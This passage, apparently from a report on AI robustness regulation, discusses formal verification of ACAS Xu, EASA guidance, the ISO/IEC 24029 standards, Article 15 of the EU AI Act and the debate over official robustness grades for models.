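A proof for ACAS Xu covers every combination of the five inputs within the stated ranges, whereas an image certificate covers only a small region around one picture. The proof checks the output against a rule that engineers wrote. They can write such rules because the inputs are physical quantities, but nobody can write a comparable rule for which combinations of 150,528 pixel values make a picture of a ship.

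Even so, a proof about single outputs does not establish that two aircraft will never collide, because that also depends on a long sequence of outputs, the sensors and how both aircraft move. The networks are also research prototypes, since the industry standard for ACAS Xu uses the tables. In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed using the networks in most cases and parts of the tables where verification fails.

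In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to verify that a model is stable across all the conditions it is meant for, meaning that small input changes cause only small output changes. It also asks them to verify the model's robustness in adverse conditions, such as rare combinations of inputs, and to repeat the checks on the version that runs on the aircraft. EASA treats formal methods as one way to provide this evidence but does not require a proof. In November 2025 it proposed more formal specifications based on this work.

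### ISO/IEC 24029

Outside aviation, the main international standard on the subject is ISO/IEC 24029, which deals with assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview from 2021, which the European standards bodies adopted in December 2023. As the contents of CEN-CENELEC's *ISO/IEC TR 24029-1* (2023) show, it divides the methods into three groups:

- statistical methods, which measure performance on sets of test data
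- formal methods, which prove a property, for example with a solver or by computing bounds
- empirical methods, which include field trials, testing after the event and benchmarks

ISO (2023) published Part 2, on choosing and using formal methods, in August 2023. In June 2026, ISO's page still listed Part 3, on statistical methods, as a draft on which voting had closed.

The draft of Part 3 (ISO, 2025) mostly sets out a procedure for assessing robustness. Before testing, an organisation must define the conditions in which the system will operate, the changes it should withstand and the threshold for passing. It must test the changes one at a time where possible, and in meaningful combinations. After release, it must repeat the assessment regularly, more often where the risks are higher.

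One of the tests measures how far performance drops. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 95% of words right in quiet rooms and 91% in traffic noise. It passes if the organisation's maximum allowed drop is five points and fails if it is three. The draft says that the threshold should depend on the task and on good practice, but gives no number. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard correctly, and one could pass a model that the other fails.

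Another test estimates the probability that a random change within the allowed range causes an error, and compares it with a critical value. This test suits accidental faults but can badly mislead about attacks. For example, the ship-or-truck classifier from the background section would pass with any sensible critical value, although an attacker could easily fool it.

The draft covers attacks only briefly. It suggests measuring the error rate under a fixed maximum change to the input and names FGSM and PGD as possible methods. It does not specify the size of that change or the number of attack steps, and it does not require attacks designed for the defence being tested. A network with catastrophic overfitting could pass such a test with FGSM but have 0% accuracy against PGD.

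Britain helped develop a broader AI security standard, EN 304 223, with the European standards institute ETSI. According to a government answer published by the UK Parliament, the standard sets requirements for developers, deployers and those who look after data, and a method for assessing conformity is being prepared.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life.

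The article deals with accidents and attacks separately. Under robustness, it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Under cybersecurity, it requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Possible measures include adversarial training, filters that detect suspicious inputs, and human checks of the results.

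Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum score for testing robustness. The European Commission must instead encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Developers must state in the instructions for use what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they tested for. A separate article requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models but does not prescribe a particular test.

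In practice, much will depend on harmonised standards, since a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 24029-1, but this does not create such a presumption because the document is a technical report that describes methods without setting requirements.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Developers therefore do not yet have to comply with Article 15, and no court has had to decide what "appropriate" means for a model's accuracy under attack. Aircraft remain under aviation law, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

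### The debate over official grades

None of these standards and laws grades models by level of robustness. EASA's numbered levels describe how AI shares work with people, from assistance at level 1 to advanced automation at level 3, so a system's level does not indicate how robust it is.

Chen and Das want robustness to be graded, and they suggest that some high-risk uses should require one of the higher levels on their scale, much as a car may need different degrees of automation for motorways and city streets. They argue that levels would help with audits, standards and tracking progress, and they compare the process to the regular inspection of cars. They also think insurers may set strict requirements for failures caused by AI.

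The interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues support part of this case. Analysts who believe that a well-known library makes their models secure would learn otherwise from a label that read "level 0: no robustness". Sellers can currently call almost any model robust, and a public scale would also let buyers ask for more robustness without having to understand norms and attacks.

Deciding what a robustness grade should measure is difficult, because ranking two models by the breadth of their robustness can give the opposite order from ranking them by the strength of the evidence for it. If a law made certification the top grade and required it for image classifiers, developers would have to accept the steep loss of clean accuracy shown in the comparison of methods. The same requirement might be reasonable for networks as small as those for ACAS Xu.

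A grade could also make users careless, a worry Cullen and colleagues raise about certificates, and a single official number would hide even more of the conditions than a certificate does. They also complain that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and want research to start from particular applications. A model's grade may also be a poor guide to the robustness of the product that contains it. Magika was not very robust on its own, but Gmail's rules about file extensions blocked some attacks. A robust model could also be easy to bypass if the system around it were badly designed.

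Robustness grades would also go out of date. A new attack can suddenly lower a model's measured robustness, and developers can train on a fixed test until its results are no longer meaningful. Yearly retesting, as in Chen and Das's comparison with car inspection, would partly address this, but models, unlike car brakes, face attackers who can study the previous year's test.

The case for robustness grades is strongest where a regulator can define the risk precisely. For a system that reads road signs, the regulator could specify the kinds of stickers, dirt and lighting to test, the attacker's knowledge and the highest acceptable error rate, then set two or three grades. Those grades would mean little for a malware scanner or a chatbot, so each field would need its own tests and people to keep them up to date. For uses without grades, requiring sellers to publish the threat model, the attacks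 they ran and the resulting accuracy would still help buyers see what a claim of robustness covers.
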